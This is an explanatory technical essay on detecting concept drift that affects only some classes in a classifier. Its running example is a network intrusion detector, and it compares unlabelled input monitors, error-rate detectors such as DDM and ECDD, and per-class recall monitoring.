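# Class-conditional drift monitoring: using labels that arrive after deployment to detect change in only some classes

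## What it means for drift to affect only some classes

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. An intrusion detector, for instance, labels each connection to a computer network as normal traffic or as one of several kinds of attack. Its engineers assume that the connections it classifies after deployment will resemble the ones it learned from. Over time that often stops being true, and this change is usually called concept drift, or simply drift.

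Drift can affect some classes and leave others unchanged. Suppose password-guessing attackers slow down their login attempts to get past a new security rule, while employees use the network as before. Only one class of traffic now looks different. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams*, give security as a field where this happens, because some types of attack change to get past new defences while legitimate activity stays the same. They expect the same in language processing, where one group's slang can change independently of everyone else's.

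Class-conditional drift monitoring looks for this kind of change using true labels that arrive after deployment, such as an analyst's later verdict on a connection.

### What can change

Write x for the input (the features of a connection) and y for its class. The data follow a joint distribution p(x,y), and drift is any change in that distribution over time. There are two ways to split it into factors:

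p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The class share p(y), also written π, is the fraction of connections that belong to a given class, such as password-guessing attacks. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) is the distribution of features among connections of one class, and p(x) is the distribution of features across all traffic. The probability of each label for a connection with given features is p(y|x). If all mistakes are equally serious, the best classifier picks the most probable label for every input, so p(y|x) determines the correct decision boundary, which separates inputs that should get different labels.

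The split into p(y) and p(x|y) suits the intrusion case because it gives each class its own term. Few-class drift is a change in p(x|y) for some classes but not others. In *Class Distribution Monitoring for Concept Drift Detection*, Stucchi, Frittoli and Boracchi (2022) formalise the problem in nearly the same way, as a change in the distribution of at least one class at an unknown time τ.

Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that no factor can change alone, because p(x)p(y|x) and p(y)p(x|y) must both equal p(x,y). If password-guessing attacks look different but their share stays fixed, then p(x) or p(y|x) must change too. Which of them changes depends on where the attacks move in feature space.

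In this example, 1,000 connections, of which 800 are normal and 200 are password-guessing attacks, are sorted by how fast the login attempts arrive. The detector labels very slow and slow connections as normal and everything faster as an attack. In each of the four changes below, only the attacks behave differently.

| | Very slow | Slow | Medium | Fast | Very fast | Does p(y given x) change? | Does the correct boundary move? | Errors of the existing detector |
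|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic, always | 700 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| Attacks before any change | 0 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 20 | | | 40 |
| Fast attacks get faster | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 60 | no | no | 40 |
| Medium attacks get faster | 0 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 40 | yes | no | 40 |
| A quarter of attacks slow down | 0 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 20 | yes | no | 90 |
| Half of attacks slow down | 0 | 120 | 50 | 20 | 10 | yes | yes | 140 |

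When the fast attacks get faster, they move from one speed to another, and no normal traffic occurs at either. A connection at either speed is certain to be an attack both before and after, so only the mix of inputs has changed. When medium-speed attacks speed up, the probability that a medium-speed connection is an attack falls from 83% to 67%, but "attack" is still the better label.

If a quarter of the attacks slow down, errors more than double, but the boundary is still correct. Of the slow connections, 80 are normal and 70 are attacks, and no other rule based on speed would do better. If half of the attacks slow down, 120 of the slow connections are attacks and 80 are normal. The correct label for a slow connection then changes from normal to attack, and a detector that adopted the new label would make 100 errors instead of 140.

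A change in class shares works differently, because every class keeps its own appearance. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a connection is an attack:

p(attack|x) / p(normal|x) = (π_attack / π_normal) × (p(x|attack) / p(x|normal))

If the only change to the original traffic is that attacks rise from 20% to 40% of it, the detector's recall (the fraction of a class's true members that it labels correctly) stays at 90% for attacks and 97.5% for normal traffic. Its errors still rise from 40 to 55 per 1,000, because more of the traffic belongs to the class it handles worse. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that drift detectors that track the error rate can raise an alarm on a change in shares alone. The correct boundary is still in the same place when attacks make up 40% of traffic, but it has moved at 60%, because the odds that a slow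 connection is an attack are then three to two. A large enough change in shares can therefore move the boundary wherever the classes overlap, even though the inputs within each class have not changed.

The meaning of the labels can also change. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a reader of property news who buys a house and starts looking for a holiday. The articles are written as before, but those about holiday homes are now relevant to the reader and those about dwelling houses are not. Similarly, a company that suddenly forbids remote logins changes which logins its intrusion detector should flag. An item whose label changes leaves one class and joins another, so this kind of drift affects at least two classes.

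### Real and virtual drift

Authors do not agree on the names for these differences. Real drift usually means a change in p(y|x). Virtual drift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct decision boundary where it was. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (Wang, Minku and Yao, 2017) uses the term this way and also applies it to changes in class shares. The two terms overlap, so both apply when a quarter of the attacks slow down, which changes p(y|x) without moving the boundary.

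Stucchi and colleagues use "virtual" differently, for any drift that has little effect on the error rate. The same slowdown is not virtual in this sense, because it more than doubles the errors.

The best boundary can also move without changing the existing classifier's error rate, as their own test data show. They generated two classes as round Gaussian clouds of points in a plane, with centres at (0, 0) and (δ, 0), and then moved only the second cloud. If it moves straight up, a classifier that splits the plane halfway between the original centres makes as many errors as before, but the best dividing line now tilts. With δ = 2, equal class shares and an upward move of 2, the old line misclassifies 15.9% of the points and the best new line only 7.9%. Monitoring the error rate would miss this change, although retraining would halve the errors.

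Other papers define real and virtual drift differently. Gama and colleagues list several meanings of virtual drift, including one from 2004 in which the boundary does move. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define real drift as a change in p(x|y), which would make all four changes in the table real. Before comparing two papers on "virtual" drift, it is safest to check what each one measured.

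According to *What Changed?* (2026), real drift calls for retraining, whereas virtual drift calls for reweighting the data or collecting more, and retraining in response to virtual drift wastes labels. Virtual drift can still do harm. For example, *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes inputs that become concentrated in a region with few training examples, where the learned boundary was already wrong but nobody had noticed. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) shows that virtual drift cannot change the best model for decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, but can for support vector machines, which separate classes with a maximum-margin boundary. For such reasons, in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) call the connection between a model's loss and real drift "rather vague" and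 advise against using loss to monitor for drift in general.

### How many classes, how much of each, and how fast

Drift in only a few classes can be large or small. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) classifies drift by how many classes change and whether a class changes in part or as a whole. In its notation, a class that changes in part keeps its old distribution and gains a new piece, while a class that changes as a whole has a new distribution in place of the old one.

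We can picture each class as a few clusters of dots on a map. In single-class local drift, some clusters of one class move, split or merge while everything else stays put. For example, one group of password-guessers slows down and the other groups carry on as before. In single-class global drift, all the clusters of one class move, as when every password-guesser adopts the same new tool. Aguiar and Cano also put the appearance of an entirely new class in this category. In multi-class local drift, parts of several classes change, as when some password-guessers and some port scanners, who probe machines for open services, alter their methods while others in both groups do not. In multi-class global drift, all the clusters of several classes move, and two classes may even swap places.

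Local drift in a single class was the hardest kind to detect in their benchmark, probably because it changes so few examples. If an attack type makes up 2% of traffic and a quarter of it changes, only one connection in 200 looks different.

The term "global" drift has two meanings. Korycki and Krawczyk use it for drift that affects every class, whereas Aguiar and Cano use it for a complete change within the affected classes, which may be just one. The earlier *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) classifies drift by region of the input space instead, and defines "subconcept drift" as a change in p(y|x) for some inputs but not others. Few-class drift can fall into any of Aguiar and Cano's four categories, as long as at least one class stays unchanged.

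Drift also differs in speed. Sudden drift switches from an old distribution D₀ to a new one D₁ between one item and the next, as when attackers all install a new tool overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while. Korycki and Krawczyk measure the progress of the change at item j by α = (j − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁), which rises from 0 at the start t₁ to 1 at the end t₂. Each item comes from either D₀ or D₁, and D₁ becomes more frequent as α grows. Incremental drift passes through intermediate forms, as when attackers lower their login rate a little every day. Their formula for it is (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁. If this is read literally as a mixture of probabilities, each item comes from D₁ with probability α, just as in gradual drift with uniform random draws, so the intermediate forms are a better guide to what the term means. Old patterns can also return, which Hinder and colleagues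 call reoccurring drift. Different classes can drift in different ways and at different times.

### What a drift detector does

Bayram and colleagues describe how most detectors work. The detector compares new data with reference data from a period its operators trust. It computes a statistic that measures how far the two differ and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold.

In the login speed example, 1,000 connections before any change divide into 700, 100, 120, 60 and 20 across the five speeds, counting both classes together. Pearson's statistic compares each new batch of 1,000 with these expected counts. At each speed, the difference between the observed and expected counts is squared and divided by the expected count, and the five results are added up. When traffic is unchanged, the statistic averages about 4 and exceeds 9.5 in only 5% of batches, so 9.5 is a possible threshold.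 After a quarter of the attacks slow down, the counts become 700, 150, 90, 40 and 20, which raises the statistic to about 39 and triggers the alarm.

Detection delay is one of two measures of how well a detector does this job. It is the time, or the number of items, between the change and the alarm. Stucchi and colleagues average it only over runs with no alarm before the change, because an earlier alarm cannot have been a response to the change. When drift takes time to complete, evaluators have to decide where to start measuring delay. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) measures delay from the start of the drift but sets the deadline for a valid detection relative to the drift's end. For a rare class, the delay also depends on which items are counted. If an attack type makes up 1% of traffic, a delay of 50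 examples of that attack is a delay of about 5,000 connections.

The other number is the average run length, ARL0, which is the expected number of items before a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the chance of a false alarm at each test is a constant α (a different α from the one for speed), ARL0 is 1/α tests. The login detector has a 5% chance per batch, so it raises a false alarm every 20 batches on average, or every 20,000 connections. A false alarm can come much sooner than the average. With an ARL0 of 5,000 items and a test at every item, the chance of at least one false alarm within the first 5,000 items is about 63%.

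The right ARL0 depends on the consequences of an alarm. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) argues that one false alarm per 100 observations may make a detector useless if each one leads somebody to retrain a model, and that one per 5,000 may be necessary before anyone can trust the detector. A longer ARL0 makes the detector slower or less sensitive. Raising the login threshold from 9.5 to 18.5 increases ARL0 from 20 batches to about 1,000, but a milder slowdown that scored 12 would no longer trigger an alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues think the right balance depends on the application.

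Pearson's statistic needed no labels in this example, but many other detectors depend on label feedback, meaning true labels that become known after the model has made its predictions. In the cycle Gama and colleagues describe, the model makes a prediction, the true label later shows whether it was right, and the operator may then update the model. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) notes that methods that follow a classifier's errors typically assume that each label arrives before the next prediction. A security team that takes weeks to confirm an attack does not meet that assumption, and its detector has to wait for those labels before it can detect a change.

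Without labels, a detector can only find drift that changes p(x), according to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025). Such a detector would not warn the company that forbids remote logins.

The three main approaches to detecting few-class drift differ in how they use labels. An input monitor checks for change in the inputs or the model's outputs, without using true labels. A result monitor compares predictions with true labels, overall or class by class, and raises an alarm when a measure such as recall gets worse. A class-conditional monitor sorts inputs by true label, then tests whether each class's inputs still match that class's reference data.

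## Monitoring inputs without labels

An input monitor uses data that the classifier already receives, so nobody has to pay for labels or wait for them. It can also use every item instead of just the few that an analyst has checked.

Monitoring inputs without labels can save a lot of money and work. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) considered a hate-speech detector for Twitter, which then carried about 500 million tweets a day. They estimated that labelling only 0.5% of the tweets, at a dollar per 50, would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 people for 12 hours. Spending more does not always help, because some labels take too long to arrive and others never do, as Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2022) point out in *STUDD*.

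The drawback is that an input monitor works on all the classes mixed together. When one kind of attack changes, the monitor can detect it only if the effect on overall traffic is large enough to stand out from the traffic that stayed the same.

### Comparing windows of inputs

The login detector's monitor used Pearson's statistic to compare counts at five speeds. This becomes impractical with many features, because thirty features with five bins each would give about 10²¹ combinations, nearly all of them empty. Many detectors therefore measure how close the data points are to each other instead of counting them in bins. *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2015) describes one such detector, Scan-B, designed for streams with plenty of old data and very little new data.

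Scan-B measures the difference between two samples by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In principle, this means searching a large family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the samples. In practice no search is necessary, because a kernel gives the answer directly. A kernel k(x,x′) is a similarity score for two points. The usual choice is exp(−‖x−x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. For two reference points x₁ and x₂ and two new points y₁ and y₂, the calculation is:

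h = k(x₁,x₂) + k(y₁,y₂) − k(x₁,y₂) − k(x₂,y₁)

The first two terms measure similarity within each sample, and the last two measure similarity between the samples. Suppose two reference connections make 1 and 2 login attempts per minute, and σ is 1. If the two new connections also make 1 and 2 attempts, h is 0. If they make 4 and 5, they are still as similar to each other, but much less similar to the reference connections, so h rises to about 1.08. The average of h over all such pairs estimates the square of the MMD.

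Scan-B then works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the operators collect a large pool of reference data from a period they trust.
2. Each time an item arrives, the detector adds it to a test block of the most recent items and drops the oldest one.
3. It draws several reference blocks of the same size from the pool.
4. It estimates the squared MMD between the test block and each reference block, and averages the results.
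5. It divides this average by the standard deviation that the average would have if nothing had changed.
6. It raises an alarm if the result is greater than a threshold b.

Stucchi and colleagues, who tested Scan-B against their own class-conditional monitor, used blocks of 50 items and five reference blocks.

Li and colleagues' main theoretical result is a formula for choosing the threshold b. ARL0 grows roughly as e^(b²/2), so a slightly higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer. For blocks of 50, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.2 for an ARL0 of 5,000 items and about 3.4 for 10,000. In their simulations, the formula's thresholds were somewhat too low for blocks this small.

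Scan-B can detect changes in the data that don't change the average input. Li and colleagues compared it with Hotelling's T², a classical test for a shift in the mean, using blocks of 20 items and an ARL0 of 5,000. In one test, data with 20 features changed from a single Gaussian cloud to a mixture of a wide and a narrow cloud with the same centre. In the runs where Scan-B detected this change within 50 items, it took 23 items on average. Hotelling's test never detected it within 50 items. When the mean itself moved, Hotelling's test was faster, taking 2.5 items compared with 4.2 for Scan-B.

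In these tests, however, the whole stream changed at once. If only one of ten equally common classes changes, a block of 50 items contains about five changed ones. Waiting does not help much, because each new item replaces an old one and the number of changed items stays at about five.

The bandwidth σ can make this worse. Li and colleagues describe the common practice of setting it to the median distance between data points. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of pairs contain points from different classes. If the classes are far apart, the median then reflects the distance between classes, and a small movement within one class barely changes the kernel's value.

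### Monitoring where the classifier is unsure

Sethi and Kantardzic objected instead that monitors that look only at inputs raise too many alarms, because inputs can change a great deal in places where the classifier has no difficulty. Their method, MD3, tracks margin density, the fraction of items that fall where the classifier is unsure.

A linear support vector machine gives each item a score w·x + b, which is positive on one side of the decision boundary and negative on the other. The margin contains every item with a score between −1 and 1. Decision trees have no such margin, so Sethi and Kantardzic trained 20 trees, each on a random half of the features. They counted an item as uncertain if the trees' average probability for the more likely of the two classes was at most 75%.

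MD3 keeps a running average of margin density:

MD_t = λ MD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) S_t

S_t is 1 if the item at time t falls in the margin and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is (N − 1)/N, so with N = 500 each new item has a weight of 1/500 in the average. MD3 signals possible drift when the average is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above or below its usual value, and the authors used two. It uses labels only after such an alarm, when it collects N of them and retrains the classifier only if they show that accuracy has fallen.

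An experiment on synthetic data shows the benefit by shifting the data the same distance in two directions. When the data moved away from the classifier's boundary, the error rate stayed the same and margin density changed by 0.04. When the data moved towards the boundary, the error rate rose by 5 percentage points and margin density rose by 0.42. The Hellinger distance, which compares the input distributions without using the classifier, was 0.58 in both cases.

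They also tested MD3 on four security data sets, covering spam, phishing and network intrusions. MD3 raised two false alarms in total, while a monitor based on the Hellinger distance raised seven. An alarm counted as false if accuracy had not fallen significantly after it, so some of these alarms may have been responses to real changes in the data. MD3 needed labels for 5% to 19% of each stream, and its average accuracy was within about 1.3 percentage points of a detector that had every label. All the tests had only two classes, so they give little evidence of how margin density behaves when one class in ten changes.

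In STUDD, Cerqueira and colleagues train a second model to imitate the classifier's predictions, then look for drift by checking whether the imitation gets worse. This needs no true labels.

### What mixing the classes hides

How much does an input monitor lose when only one class changes? Write π_j for the share of class j, p_j(x) for the distribution of its inputs before the change and p′_j(x) for the distribution afterwards. The overall input distribution p(x) is the sum of all the class distributions, each multiplied by its share. If only class j changes and the shares stay fixed, the terms for every other class cancel:

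p′(x) − p(x) = π_j (p′_j(x) − p_j(x))

The overall change has the same shape as the change within the class, but its size is multiplied by π_j. Total variation distance, the smallest fraction of items that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is multiplied by the same factor. In the login example, when a quarter of the attacks slow down, the distance is 0.25 among attacks but only 0.05 for all traffic, because attacks are 20% of traffic.

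MMD shrinks by the factor π_j too. Scan-B estimates the squared MMD, which shrinks by π_j². For a class that makes up 10% of the stream, the overall squared MMD is one-hundredth of the squared MMD within the class. Sethi and Kantardzic also warn that monitors of the input distribution are ineffective at tracking changes in minority classes.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more useful than a distance for estimating how much longer detection takes. It is the average evidence per item that the data now come from the new distribution and not the old one. Li and colleagues note that detection delay is typically proportional to the threshold divided by this divergence, so halving the evidence per item roughly doubles the delay.

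The chain rule for KL divergence splits the evidence in a labelled stream in two ways. Splitting by class first gives:

KL(p′(x,y) ‖ p(x,y)) = π_j KL(p′_j ‖ p_j)

There is only one term because the shares and the other classes have not changed. Splitting by input first gives the same total in two parts:

KL(p′(x,y) ‖ p(x,y)) = KL(p′(x) ‖ p(x)) + the average of KL(p′(y|x) ‖ p(y|x)) over the new inputs

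An input monitor can use only the first part of the evidence. The second part, which comes from how the labels at each input have changed, is unavailable without labels.

When a quarter of the attacks slow down, the labelled stream carries 0.047 units of evidence per connection and the unlabelled stream carries 0.019, so even an ideal input monitor would need about 2.5 times as many connections to detect the change. Nearly all of the lost evidence comes from slow connections. An input monitor can detect that slow connections are 50% more common, but a detector needs labels to learn that attacks have risen from 20% to 47% of them.

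Sometimes the unlabelled stream is as informative about a change as the labelled one. When the fast attacks get faster, for example, only attacks occur at the speeds involved, so a label adds no information, and both streams carry 0.044 units per connection. In general, an ideal input monitor can match a detector with labels if the classes do not overlap and the change does not make them overlap.

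An ideal monitor would have to be designed with advance knowledge of the new distribution. Real monitors are built without this knowledge and often use cruder summaries of the data.

Suppose a stream has ten equally common classes and a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The mean of one class moves by 1, and a detector raises an alarm when an average is three standard errors away from its old value. The standard error of an average of n items is the standard deviation divided by √n. For the changed class, the shift of 1 equals three standard errors when n is 9, and it takes about 90 items from the stream to collect nine of that class.

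The overall mean moves by only 0.1. If the overall standard deviation is also 1, this shift equals three standard errors after 900 items. An overall standard deviation of 1 means that all ten classes had the same mean at the start. If their means were spread out enough to make it 2, the detector would need 3,600 items. (At each of these sample sizes, the test has about an even chance of raising the alarm.)

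In general, detecting the change takes 9/π_j items from the stream using the class mean and 9σ²/π_j² using the overall mean, where π_j is the changed class's share of the stream and σ is the overall standard deviation. Halving π_j therefore doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of statistic. If all ten classes start with the same distribution, an ideal input monitor needs about seven times as many items as a detector with labels, rather than ten times. If the classes start far apart, the ideal monitor needs hardly any more items than the detector with labels, because it can recognise the cluster that moved. The overall mean does worst in that case, because the distance between the classes adds to its noise.

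An input monitor can offset some of the dilution by comparing larger windows, but this takes more computation. Calculating MMD directly means comparing every pair of points, so a window ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* reduces the number of comparisons by splitting the data into batches, measuring the distance for each batch, and applying a t-test to the results. The usual alternative is to recalculate the distance for the full window after each of many random reshufflings. For 5,000 items, using 100 batches takes roughly 100,000 times fewer comparisons than using 1,000 reshufflings.

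An input monitor can detect a change sooner than a detector with labels when labels are scarce or late. In the ten-class example, 90 labelled items give as much evidence of the change as 900 unlabelled ones. If analysts label fewer than one item in ten, chosen at random, the overall mean will usually reveal the change first. With an overall standard deviation of 2, the threshold is one item in 40. In the case that needs 900 unlabelled items, the input monitor is also faster if every item gets a label but the labels arrive more than 810 items late.

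### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

If the shares are fixed and only class j changes, p(x) must change too, because the right-hand side of the equation for one-class drift is zero only when p′_j and p_j are the same. A monitor of the full input distribution can therefore detect this drift in principle, though doing so may be hard.

Monitoring inputs can reveal changes that barely affect the classifier's errors. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (Stępka and Stefanowski, 2025) simulates a change in which one cluster of points in class 1 disappears. The average of that class's second feature falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the averages for class 0 stay the same. A model retrained after the change makes almost the same predictions as the old one, so its results would give little sign of the change.

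Many practical monitors test one feature at a time, and these can miss even one-class drift. Suppose half of the attackers work quickly by day and the other half slowly by night, and then the two groups exchange hours. The distributions of speed and hours each stay the same, although the combination of the two has changed.

When two or more classes change, their effects on p(x) can cancel completely. In another of the simulations by Stępka and Stefanowski, two clusters exchange labels but no point moves. The average position of class 0 goes from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.5), and that of class 1 goes from (0.5, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.5). If the classes are equally large, the overall average is (0.5, 0.5) before and after. No input monitor could detect this change, however much data it had, even though the old and retrained models disagree on about half of the points.

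Relabelling has the same effect, as when the company forbids remote logins. If class proportions can also change, a change in only one class-conditional distribution can leave the overall input distribution unchanged. Suppose the company cancels the access rights of a random tenth of its staff, who keep logging in as before. Their connections now count as unauthorised, which changes the distribution of the unauthorised class. The normal class shrinks but keeps the same distribution, and the overall traffic does not change.

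In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) show how common monitors respond to a change of this kind. They trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental-health condition, and built a causal model of the survey to generate new respondents. Over 20 steps, they halved the strength of the link between how much a person's condition interfered with work and whether the person sought treatment. The distribution of the survey answers that the classifier used as inputs did not change.

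The classifier's precision, meaning the fraction of people it predicted had sought treatment who really had, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, with a low of 0.64 along the way. The researchers checked three kinds of input monitor at the start and after each step:

- One monitor used principal component analysis, which compresses the features into a few combinations and measures how much information is lost. It raised no alarm at any of the 21 checks.
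- Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which compare the distribution of one feature at a time, found no significant change in the three features that mattered most to the classifier.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, passed its alarm threshold for at least one of the 22 features at 14 of the 21 checks.

Lafrance and colleagues attribute the alarms in the third case to sampling noise, because the alarms did not become more common as the drift grew and because a monitor that tests 22 features has many chances to exceed its threshold. This is plausible, since the simulation kept the inputs fixed by design. That design also meant the monitors were certain to fail. The experiment is more useful for showing what an operator would have seen, which was either no alarm or a series of alarms unrelated to the actual problem.

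The opposite problem occurs when the class shares change but the classes themselves stay the same. If attacks rise from 20% to 40% of traffic in the login example, the expected counts per 1,000 connections go from 700, 100, 120, 60 and 20 to 525, 100, 215, 120 and 40. Pearson's statistic for these counts is about 199, compared with a threshold of 9.5, and is about five times its value when a quarter of the attacks slow down. Even a rise from 20% to 25% gives a statistic of about 12, which is enough to raise an alarm.

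The operator may want to know that attacks have become more common, but the alarm does not distinguish this from a change in the attacks themselves. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes a related weakness in most drift detectors, which report when drift occurred but not where in feature space.

### Sorting by predicted class

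Without labels, a monitor could still sort inputs by the class the classifier predicts and test each group separately. In the ten-class example, if the classes are far enough apart that the classifier makes almost no mistakes, each group will closely match a true class. The shift would then show up after about 90 items, as it does with true labels.

Sorting inputs by predicted class cannot reveal everything that labels do. The classifier computes its prediction from x, so the prediction adds no information to x. Sorting can help a monitor that uses a crude statistic such as the overall mean, but it adds nothing to an ideal input monitor, and it cannot detect a swap or relabelling that leaves p(x) unchanged.

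Another difficulty is that drift can change which group an item ends up in. When a quarter of the attacks slow down, the login detector labels the 50 additional slow attacks as normal, which puts them in the predicted-normal group. The table compares grouping by predicted labels with grouping by true labels, using Pearson's statistic and a 5% false-alarm rate for each group. The expected counts are each group's old proportions multiplied by its new size.

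| Group | Expected counts | Counts after the slowdown | Pearson's statistic | Threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted normal | 744 very slow, 106 slow | 700 very slow, 150 slow | 20.6 | 3.8 | yes |
| Predicted attack | 90 medium, 45 fast, 15 very fast | 90 medium, 40 fast, 20 very fast | 2.2 | 6.0 | no |
| Truly normal | 700 very slow, 80 slow, 20 medium | 700 very slow, 80 slow, 20 medium | 0 | 6.0 | no |
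| Truly attack | 20 slow, 100 medium, 60 fast, 20 very fast | 70 slow, 70 medium, 40 fast, 20 very fast | 141 | 7.8 | yes |

With predicted labels, the monitor raises an alarm for the wrong class. Its operators would look for a change in how employees log in, while the predicted attacks would seem normal. With true labels, the monitor raises the alarm for attacks, and the statistic is almost seven times as large.

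Sorting by predicted class works better when the changed items stay on their own side of the decision boundary. If the fast attacks get faster, for instance, the detector still labels all of them as attacks, so the alarm is for the right group, but the change causes no additional errors. The method is least reliable when drift carries items across the boundary, which is also when the classifier makes more mistakes.

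A monitor could avoid the problem by leaving out items that the classifier is unsure about, but only if the misclassified items were near the boundary. One of Sethi and Kantardzic's synthetic tests suggests that they may not be. In that test, every feature changed at once and the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but margin density changed by 5 points or less. Most of the new mistakes must therefore have been outside the margin, where the classifier was confident, so leaving out uncertain items would have kept nearly all of those mistakes in the wrong group.

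## Monitoring the classifier's results class by class

A result monitor raises an alarm when the classifier gets worse, which is usually what operators care about. They need to know when the detector starts catching a smaller fraction of attacks, but they may not need to look at a change in traffic that causes no extra errors.

Result monitors also respond to changes in the correct labels when the inputs stay the same. For example, when the company forbids remote logins, the detector's errors rise as soon as the analysts' labels reflect the new rule.

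Another advantage is that a result monitor needs only the predicted class and the true class of each labelled item, however many features the data have. Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, chose to monitor these pairs because tests on the full data lose power when there are many features or the drift is small. If the classifier stays fixed, a change in the pairs means that the data have changed, but the data can also change without affecting the pairs.

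### Overall error

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and three co-authors published in 2004, tracks the overall error rate. After i items, p_i is the fraction that the classifier has labelled wrongly, and s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i) is its standard error. While the data stay the same, p_i settles down and s_i shrinks. DDM records the values p_min and s_min at the point where p_i + s_i is lowest, and applies two rules:

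- It gives a warning if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min.
- It signals drift if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

The operator then discards the model and trains a new one.

Because p_i averages over every item since the start or the last reset, DDM is slower to detect drift after a long stable period. Suppose the login detector has had an error rate of 4%, and a quarter of the attacks then slow down, which raises the error rate to 9%. If the change comes after 1,000 connections, DDM needs about 330 more to signal drift. After 10,000 it needs about 850 more, and after 100,000 about 2,500 more.

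Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, avoided this problem with a detector called ECDD, which gives recent items more weight. It keeps a plain average of all errors, p̂, as an estimate of the old error rate, and a second average that forgets:

Z_t = (1 − λ) Z_(t−1) + λ X_t

X_t is 1 if prediction t was wrong and 0 if it was right. The ECDD paper sets λ to 0.2. ECDD signals drift when Z_t > p̂ + Lσ_Z, where σ_Z is the standard deviation of Z_t when nothing has changed. After the first few items, σ_Z is close to √(p̂(1 − p̂)λ/(2 − λ)).

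The control limit L sets the rate of false alarms. The right value for a given ARL0 depends on the error rate, so Ross and colleagues found it by simulation for many error rates and fitted a formula to the results. DDM has no such setting. Anyone using the published formulas should check them first, because the one for an ARL0 of 1,000 items probably contains a misprint. At an error rate of 10%, it gives an L of only 1.9, while the formulas for 100 and 400 items give 2.2 and 3.4, and a longer ARL0 needs a higher limit.

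ECDD worked well in tests where the change affected every class. One test swapped the labels of the two classes halfway through a stream of 400 items. A simple linear classifier that kept learning without a detector averaged 52% accuracy over the stream, compared with 90% when it restarted its training after ECDD detected a change.

### How a small class disappears in the average

Overall error is much less useful when only a small class changes. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall on every class, and one class makes up 2% of the stream. If recall on that class falls to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 percentage points, from 90% to 89.2%.

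The number of items needed to detect the change also differs greatly. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of the average over n items is 0.3/√n, so the fall of 0.008 equals three standard errors when n is about 12,700.

For the class's own recall, the same formula gives only about five members of the class, which is too few for it to be reliable. An exact calculation gives nine. If recall is still 90%, the chance that the classifier gets five or more of the nine wrong is about 0.09%, slightly below the chance of a deviation of three standard errors in one direction. If recall has fallen to 50%, that chance is one in two. Collecting nine members of the class takes about 450 items from the stream, so monitoring recall is about 28 times as fast.

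DDM needs even more than the 12,700 items, because its average includes all the old data. If the change comes after 10,000 items, the average error rate climbs towards 10.8%, but the threshold is 10.9%, so only a chance fluctuation would trigger an alarm. If it comes after 100,000 items, DDM needs about 34,000 more to detect it. ECDD has the opposite problem of averaging too little data. With λ = 0.2, its moving average is as noisy as an average of nine items. At this error rate, that means a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which hides a rise of 0.8 points.

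### Monitoring the recall of one class

The obvious remedy is to give the small class its own monitor. Wang, Minku and colleagues (2013), in *Concept Drift Detection for Online Class Imbalance Learning*, adapted DDM in this way and called the result DDM-OCI. It monitors the recall of the minority class and works as follows:

1. Each time an item of the minority class arrives, the detector updates a time-decayed recall, R = 0.9R + 0.1c, where c is 1 if the classifier labelled the item correctly and 0 if it did not.
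2. It sets p_i to this recall and calculates s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i), as DDM does for the error rate.
3. It records p_max and s_max when p_i + s_i is at its highest.
4. If p_i − s_i ≤ p_max − 2s_max, it gives a warning and starts storing items.
5. If p_i − s_i ≤ p_max − 3s_max, it signals drift, discards the model and all recorded values, and trains a new model on the items stored since the warning.
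6. It then makes no new detections for 50 items.

DDM-OCI monitors only the minority class, so an alarm concerns that class. The method assumes that the operator already knows which class that is.

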